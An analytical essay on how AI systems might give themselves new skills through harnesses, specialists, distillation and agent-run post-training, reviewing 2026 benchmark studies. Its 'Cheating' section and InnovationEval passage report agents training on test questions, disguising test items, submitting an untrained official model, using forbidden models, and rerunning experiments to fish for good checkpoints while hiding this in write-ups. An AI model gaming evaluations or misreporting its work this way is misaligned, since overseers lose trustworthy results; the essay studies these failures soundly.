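The probable reason appears in OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which covers the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Sol therefore had to work out the game again at each move from only a list of past moves and brief notes. Keeping the reasoning and using compaction raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut its output tokens to about a sixth.

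The old harness had been erasing what the models worked out, so part of what looked like a weak domain was a fault in the surrounding software. The two settings taught the models nothing about puzzles. A system that could recognise such a fault in its own harness would recover the skill without any training. The gain still depended on the model, because Sol with both settings scored far below Astra, though on a different set of games. Sol had scored 7.8% in the Standard harness. The new model added about 55 points in that harness, and changing the harness added another 37. OpenAI's launch table put Astra's 99.9% directly beside Sol's 7.8%, with a footnote about Astra's harness, which makes the whole gain appear to come from the new model.

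Other evidence suggests that such leaps are unusual once a harness works properly. *Doc2Harness* (2026) cites a coding test in which the choice of harness shifted scores by 27.4 points, almost as much as the choice of model, at 29.4. Liu and Han observe that one harness in that test scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one, so some of the spread reflected how well people had connected the harnesses to the benchmark. In their experiment, they ran seven models through three mature coding harnesses and also repeated runs with nothing changed. On the 45 hardest tasks, swapping the harness changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, the same as rerunning the same harness. There were exceptions, such as a harness that trailed by 8 to 9 points with one model but led another harness by 14 with a different model. They also cite a study of 35 consecutive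 releases of one harness, which found no significant gain in score while token use nearly doubled.

Repairing a bad harness can therefore help a great deal, much more than polishing a good one, so software is a powerful way to self-provision when something is blocking a skill the model already has.

### Agents that build their own harnesses

Human engineers wrote the harnesses in those comparisons. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Harness*, asked whether a model could improve its own. They gave three models a minimal harness and tasks from three benchmarks: terminal commands, software repair, and work across several apps. The procedure ran in a loop:

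1. The model attempts the tasks, and the system groups its failures by cause.
2. The same model reads the groups and proposes several small changes, each aimed at one cause.
3. The system tests each change on the tasks whose failures the model saw and on a second set that it never saw.
4. It keeps a change only if the number of passes falls on neither set and rises on at least one.

Scores improved for all nine pairs of model and benchmark. The model GLM-5 had both the largest gain, from 44.4% to 85.0% on the app tasks, and the smallest, from 52.0% to 55.5% on software repair. The harness changes dealt mostly with working habits. One made a model change course after 50 tool calls, and another told a model not to repeat a failed command unchanged. In one task, Qwen3.5 ran into a series of editing errors, deleted the file it was supposed to deliver and stopped. With its revised harness, the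 error triggered a reminder to produce the missing file, and the model produced it.

The smallest of these gains may be chance, since Liu and Han cite ten reruns on the full version of the same repair benchmark whose scores differed by up to 6 points with nothing changed. Results on the unseen tasks were also used to decide which changes to keep, so the gains on those tasks are probably slightly inflated. The large gains are too big to be explained by either effect, but the starting harness was deliberately bare, which left a lot of room for improvement.

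*HarnessDev* (Wu and colleagues, 2026) set a harder task. Each of six models had to build a complete harness from a program that ran but scored zero on every benchmark. The resulting harnesses did much worse than human-built ones on coding and web research, but matched or beat them on writing and machine learning experiments. According to Daniel Vaughan's *HarnessDev* (2026), a developer's blog post about the study, the best builder, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 67.8 overall in its own harnesses, against 86.2 for the human-built references. It scored 52.4% against 92.2% on web research, but its medal rate in machine learning competitions was 32.9% against 24.0%.

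Each model then had ten rounds to improve its harness. Qwen 3.7 Max gained 13.9 points on the tasks it could see but only 1.4 on hidden ones. Of nine versions that the models declared final, only two matched their builder's best result on the hidden tasks, so the models judged their own progress poorly. The gains also depended on which model ran the harness. GPT-5.5's improvements added 3.8 points on hidden tasks when GPT-5.5 ran the harness, but lowered the score by 10.3 points when Gemini 3.1 Pro did. This dependence matters little when a system builds a harness for itself, until the system retrains and becomes, in effect, a different model.

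In the *Hyperagents* experiments, Zhang and colleagues also let the program rewrite its own self-improvement procedure. It kept an archive of earlier versions and could branch from any of them, which helped it escape dead ends. Besides the robot task, it learned to predict which research papers a conference had accepted, with 71% accuracy compared with 63% for an existing open-source reviewer. The researchers then applied the improvement procedure to a new subject, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. After 50 attempts, the original procedure had produced no median gain, while the procedure developed on paper review and robot tasks had produced a large one. This is some evidence that skill at building skills can transfer between subjects. The underlying language model, the tasks and the scoring stayed fixed throughout, and people had written the rule for choosing which version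 to build on.

*Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a survey, reports that beyond a basic level of competence, mid-sized models propose harness changes about as useful as those from the strongest models, and that models of intermediate ability benefit most from the changes. *HarnessX* (2026) found a similar pattern on a benchmark of household tasks, where its system raised the score of a small model by 44.0 points and that of the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 11.2. If this pattern holds, superhuman AI research skill may add little to improving harnesses and would matter more in designing training runs. Harness changes also tend to overfit, working on the practice tasks but failing on others. *TTHE* (Nie et al., 2026) identifies the reliability of stand-in measures as a central difficulty where no trusted score exists.

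### Comparing the routes

| | Retraining | Specialist model | Software or harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of building | Highest, since it trains the whole model and must retest old skills | Lower for a narrow task | Usually lowest, with no training run |
| Speed in use | No extra step | A call, plus time to prepare the question | Very fast for a small program, slower with added checks |
| Reliability | Uneven, like the model's other skills | Good within its task, poor outside it | Exact where someone can state the rules |
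| Risk to existing skills | Considerable | Very low | Low, and easy to undo |

Each of these tendencies has exceptions. A specialist that has to understand people in general might need to be almost as large as the main model. A system that keeps its old parameters can undo a bad retraining run if it detects what it lost. A single harness change takes few resources, but searching for good ones takes many trial runs. If a search uses 50 million tokens and the improved harness saves 20,000 tokens a task, it takes 2,500 tasks to save as many tokens as the search used.

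Software can also do damage. According to Shah and Kathrotia, automatic improvement often adds rules for problems that never occurred, and instruction files keep growing until they contradict themselves. Editing every part of a harness at once can leave it worse than the original, for example when a new filter removes an error message that a new check needs.

Before choosing a route, a system has to find out why it fails. Shah and Kathrotia describe a test for this. If the model reaches the right answer in its reasoning but a tool rejects it or an instruction is lost from the conversation history, the problem is in the harness. If the tools work and the model has all the information it needs but every attempt still fails on the substance, a better harness won't help, and the system needs training or a specialist. In a negotiation, though, the system may not recognize the right answer.

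### The joining problem

The argument's fourth premise is that the system can use the specialist it has built. To do that, it must notice that the situation calls for the specialist, put the question in a form the specialist can process, judge the answer, and act on it in time. A system can fail at this even if all its parts are good. In the *Hyperagents* experiments, the first version of the paper reviewer scored zero because it did not give its answers in the required format. Zhang and colleagues attribute the zero to the interface rather than to a lack of reviewing ability in the language model. *When Agents Fail* (2026) treats the ability to use a given harness as a separate capability that varies across pairings of model and harness.

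A chess engine is one of the easiest specialists to connect to another system. A chess game is unmistakable, so the system can tell when to call the engine. The whole position fits on one line of text, including whose turn it is and which castling moves remain available. A simple program can check that the engine's reply is a legal move. Most games leave at least several seconds for the call, and the engine's past results are good reason to trust it.

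Now suppose the main system is negotiating the price of some machines on a call with a supplier, and can consult a specialist negotiator. The supplier mentions that delivery slots are filling up. This might be a helpful warning or a way of applying pressure, and recognizing that it could be pressure already takes some negotiating skill. To ask for advice, the system has to pass on the relevant details, but it may not know which ones are relevant. They might include what the supplier promised last month, how urgently the buyer needs the machines, and a slight hesitation in the supplier's voice. If the specialist recommends saying nothing and waiting, the main system can't check that advice as it can check a chess move, and it may not learn for weeks whether the advice was good. The supplier can also draw conclusions from a pause of a few seconds while the system consults the specialist.

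The system could hand the whole conversation to the specialist, which would remove the delay and much of the translation. But the specialist would then need instructions on the main system's goals, how much later a delivery to accept for a lower price, and when to walk away. The main system would still have to detect when a friendly chat had turned into a negotiation, and evaluate the final deal.

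Choosing is harder with several specialists. Shah and Kathrotia describe a system that sends each query to one of several specialist versions of a harness and does better than a single version. It works on mathematics, terminal and software tasks, where the query usually shows what kind of problem it is. They also report that a large collection of tools with overlapping descriptions can make a model choose worse than it would with one simple tool. Fifty specialists in human affairs, with no clear boundaries between persuasion, negotiation and diplomacy, could be harder to use well than five.

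### Distilling a skill back

A system can avoid some of these difficulties by moving the specialist's skill into its own parameters through distillation, which trains one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). The system collects many situations of the kind the specialist handles, runs the specialist on each, and records the answers in a form it can process. It then trains a copy of its own model to give the same answers, mixing in some of its old tasks to limit forgetting. Finally, it compares the copy with the specialist on new situations and with the original model on everything else.

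The answers can carry more than a single choice. Suppose a chess program gives three possible moves probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, while the student gives them 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. The training penalty is the teacher's probability for each move times the negative logarithm of the student's, added up over the moves:

−(0.6 ln 0.2 + 0.3 ln 0.5 + 0.1 ln 0.3) ≈ 1.29

The penalty is lowest, at about 0.90, when the student's probabilities match the teacher's exactly, so the student learns that the second move is a reasonable alternative and the third is poor. It can learn more from each position this way than from a record of the best move alone, which would not contain that information.

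Distillation usually needs less trial and error than training the specialist did, because the student has good answers to copy from the start. The main system also doesn't have to score the skill again, though the student will copy the teacher's mistakes along with its successes. The student may not become as good as the teacher, especially if the teacher's strength comes from long calculation. A chess engine may examine millions of positions before it moves, and a model that imitates its moves without searching will miss some of what the search would have found. For chess, it is therefore better to keep calling the engine.

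For negotiation, even an imperfect copy of the specialist's skill would help with the joining problem. The main system could suspect that the remark about delivery slots was a pressure tactic, reply without a pause, and save the specialist for harder decisions that allow time to think. It could also judge the specialist's advice better. But distillation carries the risks of retraining, which using a separate specialist avoids, so it makes most sense for skills the system uses often and at short notice.

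## What AI agents have achieved when asked to train models

To give itself a skill by training, a system must be able to take a model that is bad at a task and make it good at it, without people choosing the data or fixing the code. Researchers began testing AI agents on this directly in 2026, mostly by giving them a small model, one processor and a deadline. The agents do fairly well when the skill already exists somewhere, for example in a stronger model whose answers they can copy. They have done much worse when asked to find a better training method than those they already knew.

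### PostTrainBench

In *PostTrainBench* (2026), Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues gave each agent a base model, a target test and ten hours on one Nvidia H100 data-centre processor. The agent had internet access but no starter code, training data or recommended settings. It had to find or make the data, write and run the training program, check the result and hand in a trained model, which the researchers scored on the target test.

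The four base models were Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B from Alibaba, SmolLM3-3B from Hugging Face (a company that hosts models and datasets), and Gemma-3-4B from Google. The number before the "B" in each name is the model's parameter count in billions. All four are far smaller than the models that power the agents. Pairing each model with each of the seven tests gives 28 tasks, and the leading agents attempted each task three times.

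The table gives scores in per cent, averaged over the four models. "With examples" means the untrained model saw a few worked examples in its prompt. The next column shows models trained by Claude Opus 4.6, the best agent in the first results. The last column shows the versions the developers released after their own post-training, which can take thousands of GPU-hours.

| Test | Task | Untrained | With examples | Trained by Opus 4.6 | Official version |
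|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 1.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 29.2 |
| GSM8K | Grade-school word problems | 20.4 | 45.0 | 41.0 | 87.0 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science, multiple choice | 8.5 | 22.6 | 25.5 | 36.2 |
| HumanEval | Short Python functions | 12.8 | 31.5 | 24.7 | 71.5 |
| BFCL | Function calling | 1.5 | 1.7 | 75.9 | 85.0 |
| Arena-Hard | Creative writing | 1.3 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 70.2 |
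| HealthBench | Health advice in conversation | 9.5 | 19.1 | 18.8 | 43.3 |
| Weighted average | | 7.5 | 18.1 | 23.2 | 51.1 |

In function calling, the model reads a plain-language request and a description of a software function, and must write the exact command that carries out the request. Another language model, GPT-5-mini, grades the writing and health tests. A program can check the answers to the other five tests.

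The average weights each test by how much official post-training improved it. If s_official and s_base are the scores of the official and untrained versions, the weight is

w = 1 / (s_official − s_base)

and Rank and colleagues then scale the seven weights so that they add up to 1. The gap is 27.5 points on AIME and 83.5 on function calling, so a point on AIME counts about three times as much. Closing the whole gap on any one test therefore adds the same 6.2 points to the average, and the average in effect measures what share of the gap an agent closed. For Opus 4.6 the share was (23.2 − 7.5) / (51.1 − 7.5), or 36%.

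Two tests account for about 60% of that gain. One is function calling, where Opus 4.6 closed nearly nine tenths of the gap. The other is GPQA, where the untrained models scored well below the 25% expected from random guessing because they often gave no answer in the expected form. Opus 4.6's models scored 25.5%, about what a model would score if it had learned only to name one of the four options.

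Rank and colleagues give much the same explanation for the early gains in general. Base models often know more than their scores suggest but put their answers in the wrong format, and a short round of training on demonstrations fixes that. They expected agents to get from 7.5% to around 30% fairly easily this way, and to find it much harder to close the rest of the gap to the official versions. The "with examples" column supports this explanation. Examples alone, without any training, raised the average to 18.1%, and on four of the seven tests they helped the small models more than ten hours of work by Opus 4.6 did. The clear exception is function calling, where examples barely raised scores but training raised them a lot.

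### What the agents did with their ten hours

In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to improve Gemma-3-4B at writing Python functions. Gemma solved none of the first 20 problems it tried. Opus 4.5 searched the web for a collection of coding exercises, wrote a training script, and added a filter that removed any exercise resembling one of the test problems. Its first training run used 203,178 examples and was 38% complete when it hit a time limit after almost six hours. The agent cut the data to 20,000 examples and finished a second run. The trained model failed to load because a configuration file was missing, and the agent diagnosed and fixed the problem. The model scored 28.7%, and a final run with 30,000 examples raised that to 37.3%. The attempt took 9 hours and 20 minutes and cost $4.62 in fees for the agent's model.

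The agent's engineering was competent. It noticed a problem at each stage and adapted, although an experienced person would probably have estimated how long the first run would take before starting it.

The agents were free to use any method, but all relied mainly on demonstrations. Only the Claude agents tried reinforcement learning on the small models, always as a second stage and almost always on tests with checkable answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in a third of its tasks and Opus 4.6 in 3%. The agents spent most of their effort trying new data and settings within the same approach. *Athanor* (2026), which describes a system for this kind of research, cites an analysis of PostTrainBench runs that found agents rarely change strategy between training attempts. In its own experiments, agents working as a team also converged on a single collection of training text.

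Many agents stopped early, some after two or three hours. One hour was enough to reach 10% to 12% on average. Opus 4.5 stopped improving after about five hours, while OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max kept improving until the time limit. Rank and colleagues also tried a twenty-hour limit but dropped it because the agents often quit before the tenth hour.

Scores also depended on the harness. GPT-5.1 Codex Max averaged 19.7% in OpenAI's own harness and 7.7% in an open-source one, which is hardly better than no training. Qwen3 Max scored 7.4% in the harness where Opus 4.5 scored 17.1%, and many of Qwen3 Max's runs ended without a usable model.

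### Narrow wins

In a few cases, a model trained by an agent beat the official version. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma-3-4B to 89% on function calling, compared with 67% for Google's release. SmolLM3-3B reached 91%, compared with 84% for a release that Hugging Face had trained to use tools. On GPQA, an agent's version of Gemma scored 33% and the official one 31%, but the test has only 448 questions, so each score has a standard error of about 2.2 points and the difference could easily be chance.

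The comparison favors the agents in one respect, because Google's model had to chat, reason, write code and handle many languages, while the agent could sacrifice all of that for one test. This matters less for self-provisioning, since a system that needed a function-calling specialist could use one that can no longer hold a conversation. The function-calling results are the best direct evidence that an agent can build a specialist better than what is publicly available, in a few hours and on one processor, although function calling is a skill that large models have had for some time.

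### Cheating

The rules forbade training on the test questions, changing the scoring software and submitting any model other than a trained version of the one supplied. A language model audited each run, and any run it flagged received the untrained model's score. In the later rounds of testing, it raised 23 flags for contaminated data across five agents. Opus 4.6, the best agent, was flagged most often, in 12 of its 84 runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro had no such flags.

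The simplest method was to download the test and train on it. MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 GPQA questions, repeated them ten times, and wrote in a code comment that the purpose was to overfit. Opus 4.6 wrote test problems into a script as if they were practice examples, in one case changing the function names but leaving the logic and test cases identical. It also checked which function-calling questions its model had failed and generated training data to target them. After several failed training attempts, Kimi K2.5 submitted the official version of Qwen3-1.7B and acknowledged this in a note in its script.

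Some of this looks more like confusion. The function-calling questions sit on Hugging Face in a subset labelled "train", and GPT-5.1 Codex Max often treated them as training data because of that label. It trained on test questions for three of the four base models. The same agent produced the 89% result, which presumably passed the audit, though Rank and colleagues acknowledge that their auditor can miss violations. In another run, the agent noted after two and a half hours that it must not use OpenAI's models to write training data. About four and a half hours and several failed attempts later, it used them anyway, probably because the instruction was no longer in its working memory.

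This is reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way that doesn't achieve what the score was meant to measure. If a system did this while training a negotiator for its own use, it would end up with a specialist that fails in real negotiations, and it might be unable to identify the cause.

### Later versions and scores

The benchmark has changed twice since March. Version 1.1, released in July 2026, tightened the defences against reward hacking. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) lists official results for that version: 27.2% for GPT-5.5, 28.6% for Claude Opus 4.7, 32.0% for Kimi K3 and 33.8% for Claude Opus 4.8. The untrained and official reference scores are the same as in March, so these figures are comparable with the earlier ones, with some allowance for the stricter rules. Opus 4.8 closed about 60% of the gap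 between those two scores, up from 36% for Opus 4.6. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, scored 9.9%, so progress was quick. The best score is now slightly above the range that Rank and colleagues expected formatting fixes to reach.

Scores on version 1.2 don't belong in that series. *RSI-Prime* (2026), a study that trained the model GLM-5.3 to train other models, lists weights for six tests in version 1.2. Function calling, the test on which agents did best, is not among them. Applying the new weights to the March results lowers Opus 4.6 from 23.2% to about 18.9%, compared with about 19.4% for the untrained models given worked examples. On that basis, no agent in March clearly did better with ten hours of training than a few examples in the prompt would have done. An agent could score lower on version 1.2 than on version 1.1 even if its work had improved.

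Function calling also made the older averages unstable. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports that one small model trained by Kimi K3 scored 76.4% on grade-school mathematics and 0% on function calling. In March, the models GPT-5.2 trained averaged 52.5% on function calling, with a standard deviation of 40.8 points across runs. A single test that an agent tends either to solve or to miss entirely can shift the average by several points.

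### Training a model to train models

The agents in these tests had to work out the routine of post-training for themselves each time. Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) argue in *AutoTrainess* that, besides coding, an agent has to plan successive attempts, build data that suit the test, keep long training jobs stable, evaluate intermediate versions and keep track of all this for many hours. Their harness sets out these stages as explicit workflows and rules. RSI-Master, by Du and colleagues, goes further. According to Gao and colleagues, it adds a reviewer that guides the research, and it regulates individual steps while encouraging the agent to explore different approaches.

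GPT-5.4 averaged 20.2% on the benchmark in March. It scored 26.2% with the AutoTrainess instructions in tests by Gao and colleagues. But they also gave agents suitable datasets in advance, used a weaker processor and ran a different version of the benchmark, so it is hard to say how much the instructions contributed.

Gao and colleagues wanted the routine in the model's parameters instead of its instructions. They built a collection of practice tasks called RSI-Dojo, mostly by automatic means:

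1. Software searched the papers of seven conferences over three years, along with an existing library of tests, for datasets that a model could train towards. Agents screened the results and kept 547 candidates.
2. Agents located each dataset and rebuilt its scoring program. This left 315 tasks that ran.
3. Filters removed tasks with unreliable scores, and tasks that failed to separate a weak model from a stronger one. The result was 281 tasks in ten subject areas.

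Frontier models then attempted the tasks, with up to five hours for each. The models repeated the same mistakes so often that the researchers wrote extra guidance on avoiding them. In a sample of 100 attempts without the guidance, 23 left the end-of-answer marker wrongly set, so the trained model didn't stop writing when it should have. Another 22 used far too little data. With the guidance, these numbers fell to 14 and 3.

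One filter then rejected attempts that showed bad habits or cheating, and another rejected attempts whose final model was no better at its task. Gao and colleagues used the 324 sessions that passed to train two models from Alibaba's Qwen family, with 9 billion and 35 billion parameters. The smaller model's PostTrainBench score rose from 7.7% to 16.5%, and the larger one's from 13.1% to 30.0%.

The next table compares the larger model, before and after, with stronger models that Gao and colleagues tested in the same setup. A training attempt counts as useful if it improved on what the agent had so far.

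| Agent's model | PostTrainBench score | Training attempts over 28 tasks | Useful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B before | 13.1 | 68 | 25% |
| Qwen3.6-35B after | 30.0 | 175 | 35% |
| GPT-5.4 | 26.2 | 586 | 19% |
| GPT-5.5 | 27.8 | 522 | 21% |
| GLM-5.2 | 29.5 | 140 | 41% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 36.4 | 202 | 49% |

Part of the gain came from greater reliability. The Qwen model completed a valid training run in only 15 of the 28 tasks before its training, and in all 28 afterwards. It also learned some sensible habits, such as looking at what the model it had trained got wrong before changing the data. Its results depended heavily on the filtering. On a shorter version of the benchmark, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-5.6, it scored 53.3 when Gao and colleagues filtered for both good habits and good outcomes, 30.7 when they filtered only for habits, and 26.1 when they filtered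 only for outcomes.

It is notable that a 35-billion-parameter model matches GPT-5.5 at this job, but the result has two qualifications. First, the Qwen models lacked a search tool, so the researchers downloaded datasets for them, including resources that other models had used in published runs of the same benchmark. Finding good data is a large part of post-training, so some of the work was already done. Second, the trained model improves models smaller than itself, and Gao and colleagues state that they have not used it to train its successor.

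### Contests and speed records

Besides post-training a language model, an agent can build a specialist by training a model on labelled examples, as entrants typically do on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions. For example, an entrant might receive medical images with diagnoses and have to train a model that labels new images correctly. The benchmark MLE-bench tests agents on 75 of these competitions, and according to Rank and colleagues, agents with elaborate harnesses have reached medal level in up to 47% of them. The trained model learns the skill from the examples, so it doesn't need a stronger model as a teacher. But the organisers had to collect and label the examples, decide what counts as success and hold back a test set. A system that lacked a skill would have to do all of that itself.

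Researchers have also asked agents to make training faster. The record for training a network to 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, was 1.98 seconds on one processor. The LessWrong post *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* reports a test in which agents tried to beat this record, with five attempts per model and a limit of 100 million tokens. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 couldn't improve on it, so they started again from an older, slower method. Claude Fable 5 did best and also exploited loopholes in the task the most. In an earlier contest to speed up the training of a small copy of GPT-2, which Rank and colleagues cite, the best agents recovered only 46% of the speed-up that people had achieved, even with hints.

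Some results are more striking. For example, AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that improves programs by repeated mutation and selection, has produced new algorithms. METR (2026), an organisation that measures the abilities of AI agents, warns that it is hard to judge how large such contributions are relative to human effort, and that people mostly report the successes.

### Asking for a new method

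Epoch AI's InnovationEval comes closer to research in the usual sense. Agents had to invent a post-training method that would do as well as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The agents had never seen the SDPO paper and had no internet access. They started from a strong existing method and had to propose ideas, write the code, run the experiments and decide what to try next. Each agent had 3,000 GPU-hours, 300 times the budget for a task in PostTrainBench.

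Claude Fable 5 found nothing that improved performance. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved a small gain, apparently by reusing older methods it already knew. On a generous reading, the gain was 35% of SDPO's, but Sol's method made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores at similar running times and counted only the part of the method that fell within the task, the gain dropped to 15% of SDPO's.

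The agents' reports made their results look better than they were. Both agents had repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the favourable ones. If a method's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten identical runs will average about 1.5 points above the true figure, so a useless method can look like progress. The agents' private reasoning showed that they understood this. There, Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing. Sol's write-up did not mention them. Both write-ups described the new mechanisms at length, although the mechanisms had little effect, and barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them. Owen and Bye conclude that a person would have to check everything such an agent produces.

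While Epoch was running the test, newer models came out that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. Epoch could therefore no longer test whether these models would invent the method themselves, but it could test how well they implemented it. GPT-6 Astra did best of all by partly rebuilding SDPO without saying so, and it searched the starting code for the name. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several poor experiments. In a further trial, Epoch gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of the three matched the original result. Having the right idea was evidently only part of the difficulty, since an agent must also persist through a long series of experiments, several of which will look like failures.

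InnovationEval has so far tested only one technique, and an agent that failed to find a match for SDPO might have done better on another. Other evidence is consistent with its result, however. *ResearchGym* (2026) took published papers, kept the data, the scoring programs and the older methods, and removed the paper's own method. An agent based on GPT-5 then had up to 24 hours on one processor to improve on the older methods. It succeeded in one run out of 15, and that run also beat the paper's own method. In July 2026, AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reported two case studies on research questions from unpublished papers. Agents running on Opus 4.8 did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. According to the post, most benchmarks of AI research consist of narrow tasks with easily verified answers, so high scores on them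 are little evidence of ability in the rest of the job.

OpenAI estimates that its agents succeed much less often at launching a training run than at monitoring one, so success again falls as a task requires more decisions. These estimates deserve some caution because OpenAI is assessing its own product, and both tasks are still far from deciding which runs are worth doing.

### Copying a skill and creating one

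When an agent makes a model better at something, the source of the improvement matters a lot for self-provisioning. The model may already have had the ability and needed only to learn the expected format, which explains much of the early progress on PostTrainBench. The agent may have copied the ability from a stronger model. Or the training may have produced an ability that no available model had.

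Agents often train their small models on a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation, and this often scores well. In the tests by Gao and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash used a larger model as a teacher in 10 runs, more than any other agent whose use of teachers they counted, and it also had the highest score. Six of those runs were on the writing and health tests, where a good answer is hard to define and copying a stronger model's answers is an easy way to avoid defining one. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never used a larger teacher, but they may still have copied stronger models indirectly, because many of the public datasets that agents download consist of text that stronger models wrote. Examples include MetaMathQA and OpenMathInstruct-2, which the RSI-Dojo model learned to choose for mathematics. The benchmark's rules allow distillation from a model that runs on the agent's own processor,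 though Gao and colleagues note that this lets an agent raise its score by a relatively simple strategy.

The tests also favour skills that existing models already have. PostTrainBench scores agents against the official version of each small model, so it mainly measures how far an agent has caught up. On the shorter version, beating the official model earns no more credit than equalling it. RSI-Dojo kept a task only if GPT-5-mini outscored an untrained Qwen3-4B on it by at least ten points, and dropped it if both scored below 20%. This is a sensible way to choose practice tasks, but it guarantees that for each of the 281 tasks, some existing model already had more of the skill. It also excludes tasks that every current model does very badly on, as would be expected in a weak domain.

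Copying could still be enough for some purposes. Suppose a system is poor at negotiation and another company sells access to a model that is good at it. The system could collect a few thousand of that model's negotiations, train a specialist on them and have most of the skill within days, if it could afford the access and the other company didn't notice or object. The criticism that the system lacks social skills would then hold only briefly. But copying a skill that somebody else already has only lets the system catch up, and rivals who can buy the same access can catch up too. Bostrom's takeover story needs persuasion and strategy well beyond anything that opponents can match, and no existing model has those skills to copy.

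A student model can sometimes surpass its teachers. Gao and colleagues report that their 35-billion-parameter model scored slightly higher than GLM-5.2, even though the models that supplied its demonstrations were weaker than GLM-5.2. A likely reason is that the demonstrations were filtered. A teacher that succeeds in half its attempts can produce a student that succeeds more often if the student trains only on the successful ones. Repeating the process with the student as the new teacher might improve results further, as self-play did for AlphaGo. The method requires a reliable score and some good attempts to start from.

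RSI-Dojo's practice tasks included many difficult mathematical problems, but the frontier models that attempted them rarely achieved a measurable improvement, so the filter discarded nearly all of those attempts. The student therefore learned little about training models for hard mathematics. On the shorter benchmark, the small models it trained closed 95% of the gap on function calling but none of it on AIME.

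## Scoring a skill the system does not have

A system that uses reinforcement learning to teach itself a skill needs a score that tracks real performance, but if it is weak at the skill, it may be unable to tell good attempts from bad ones. The score may instead come from the rules of the task or from a measuring instrument. Failing that, the system has to rely on somebody's opinion or wait to see what happens. Each signal has its own delay and its own errors, which can be false positives (credit for bad attempts) or false negatives (no credit for good ones).

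### Exact rules

A strategy game gives an exact score within minutes, but the score must measure winning. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) lists an agent that paused Tetris to avoid losing and a racing boat that went in circles to collect checkpoints. Both agents were rewarded for something close to the goal.

*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) says that a program that checks formal proofs "cannot be flattered". But the program checks only whether the proof establishes the formal statement, which may mistranslate the original problem.

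Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies in *Checking the Checkers* and found that simpler checkers make more errors. A checker that compares text may reject "0.5" when the reference answer is "1/2". Four set-ups of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers that were mathematically identical to the reference. Tests for computer programs tend to accept wrong answers instead. On 28.5% of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, a search found a repair that passed the tests but was known to be wrong.

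### Measurements held back from training

Sensors can score robot assembly by recording whether the gear turns and how much force the fitting took. Each attempt takes minutes, but the sensors are rarely wrong about either. Practice in a simulator is faster, so a system could train there and reserve the physical measurements for testing.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball without actually grasping it. A pressure sensor would have shown that the hand wasn't holding the ball. In one coding study that Gupta and Joshi review, faulty tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points but left accuracy on held-back tests almost unchanged. A held-back measurement becomes less useful each time the system uses it to choose between specialists, as happened with the unseen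 tasks in *Self-Harness*.

### Human and model judgement

For persuasion, having a judge rate the transcript is faster than measuring whether real listeners changed their minds. The judge often uses a rubric (a list of criteria with points). Rating takes a human judge minutes and a model judge seconds.

Model judges do well on familiar tasks. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a finding that strong judges agreed with human preferences on general chat over 80% of the time. It also cites two small judges whose scores were highly repeatable but correlated only weakly with those of a human panel, so a consistent judge isn't necessarily accurate. Specialist work is harder. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), three models scored 37, 30 and 8 points out of 100 on the written part of a Polish legal examination, and a model's marking differed substantially from that of the human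 examiners. Those models are now old, but a system in a weak domain still has both problems, since it fails at the task and marks it unreliably.

A rubric can leave out important qualities even when the judge applies it correctly. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports on a model trained on medical questions with a strong checker. Judges using the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without it preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. Training had improved the qualities listed in the rubric but worsened others, such as precision and brevity. A persuasion rubric might similarly reward empathy and good evidence without measuring whether anyone was convinced.

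### Outcomes that arrive late

The outcomes needed to score long-range strategy arrive years later and depend partly on luck. Suppose a good strategist succeeds in 60% of ventures and a mediocre one in 50%. After n independent ventures, the standard error of a success rate is about 0.5/√n, so it takes about 100 ventures to bring the error down to 5 percentage points and make the 10-point difference equal to two standard errors. Few companies face 100 major strategic decisions in a decade, and the decisions are not independent.

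*Proof-Carrying Cognition* proposes basing rewards on real outcomes. This suits short-term forecasts, which produce many results quickly. Strategies take longer to judge, so the system would need an earlier measure, such as market share after one year, but a company can gain market share in ways that ruin it later.

### How wrong a score can be

A score can teach even if it is often wrong. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail checker. They define J as the share of good attempts that the checker accepts minus the share of bad attempts that it accepts. In their simplified model, the proportion p of bad attempts changes at the rate

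dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If J is positive, bad attempts die out. If J is zero, the model learns nothing, and if J is negative, training makes the model worse.
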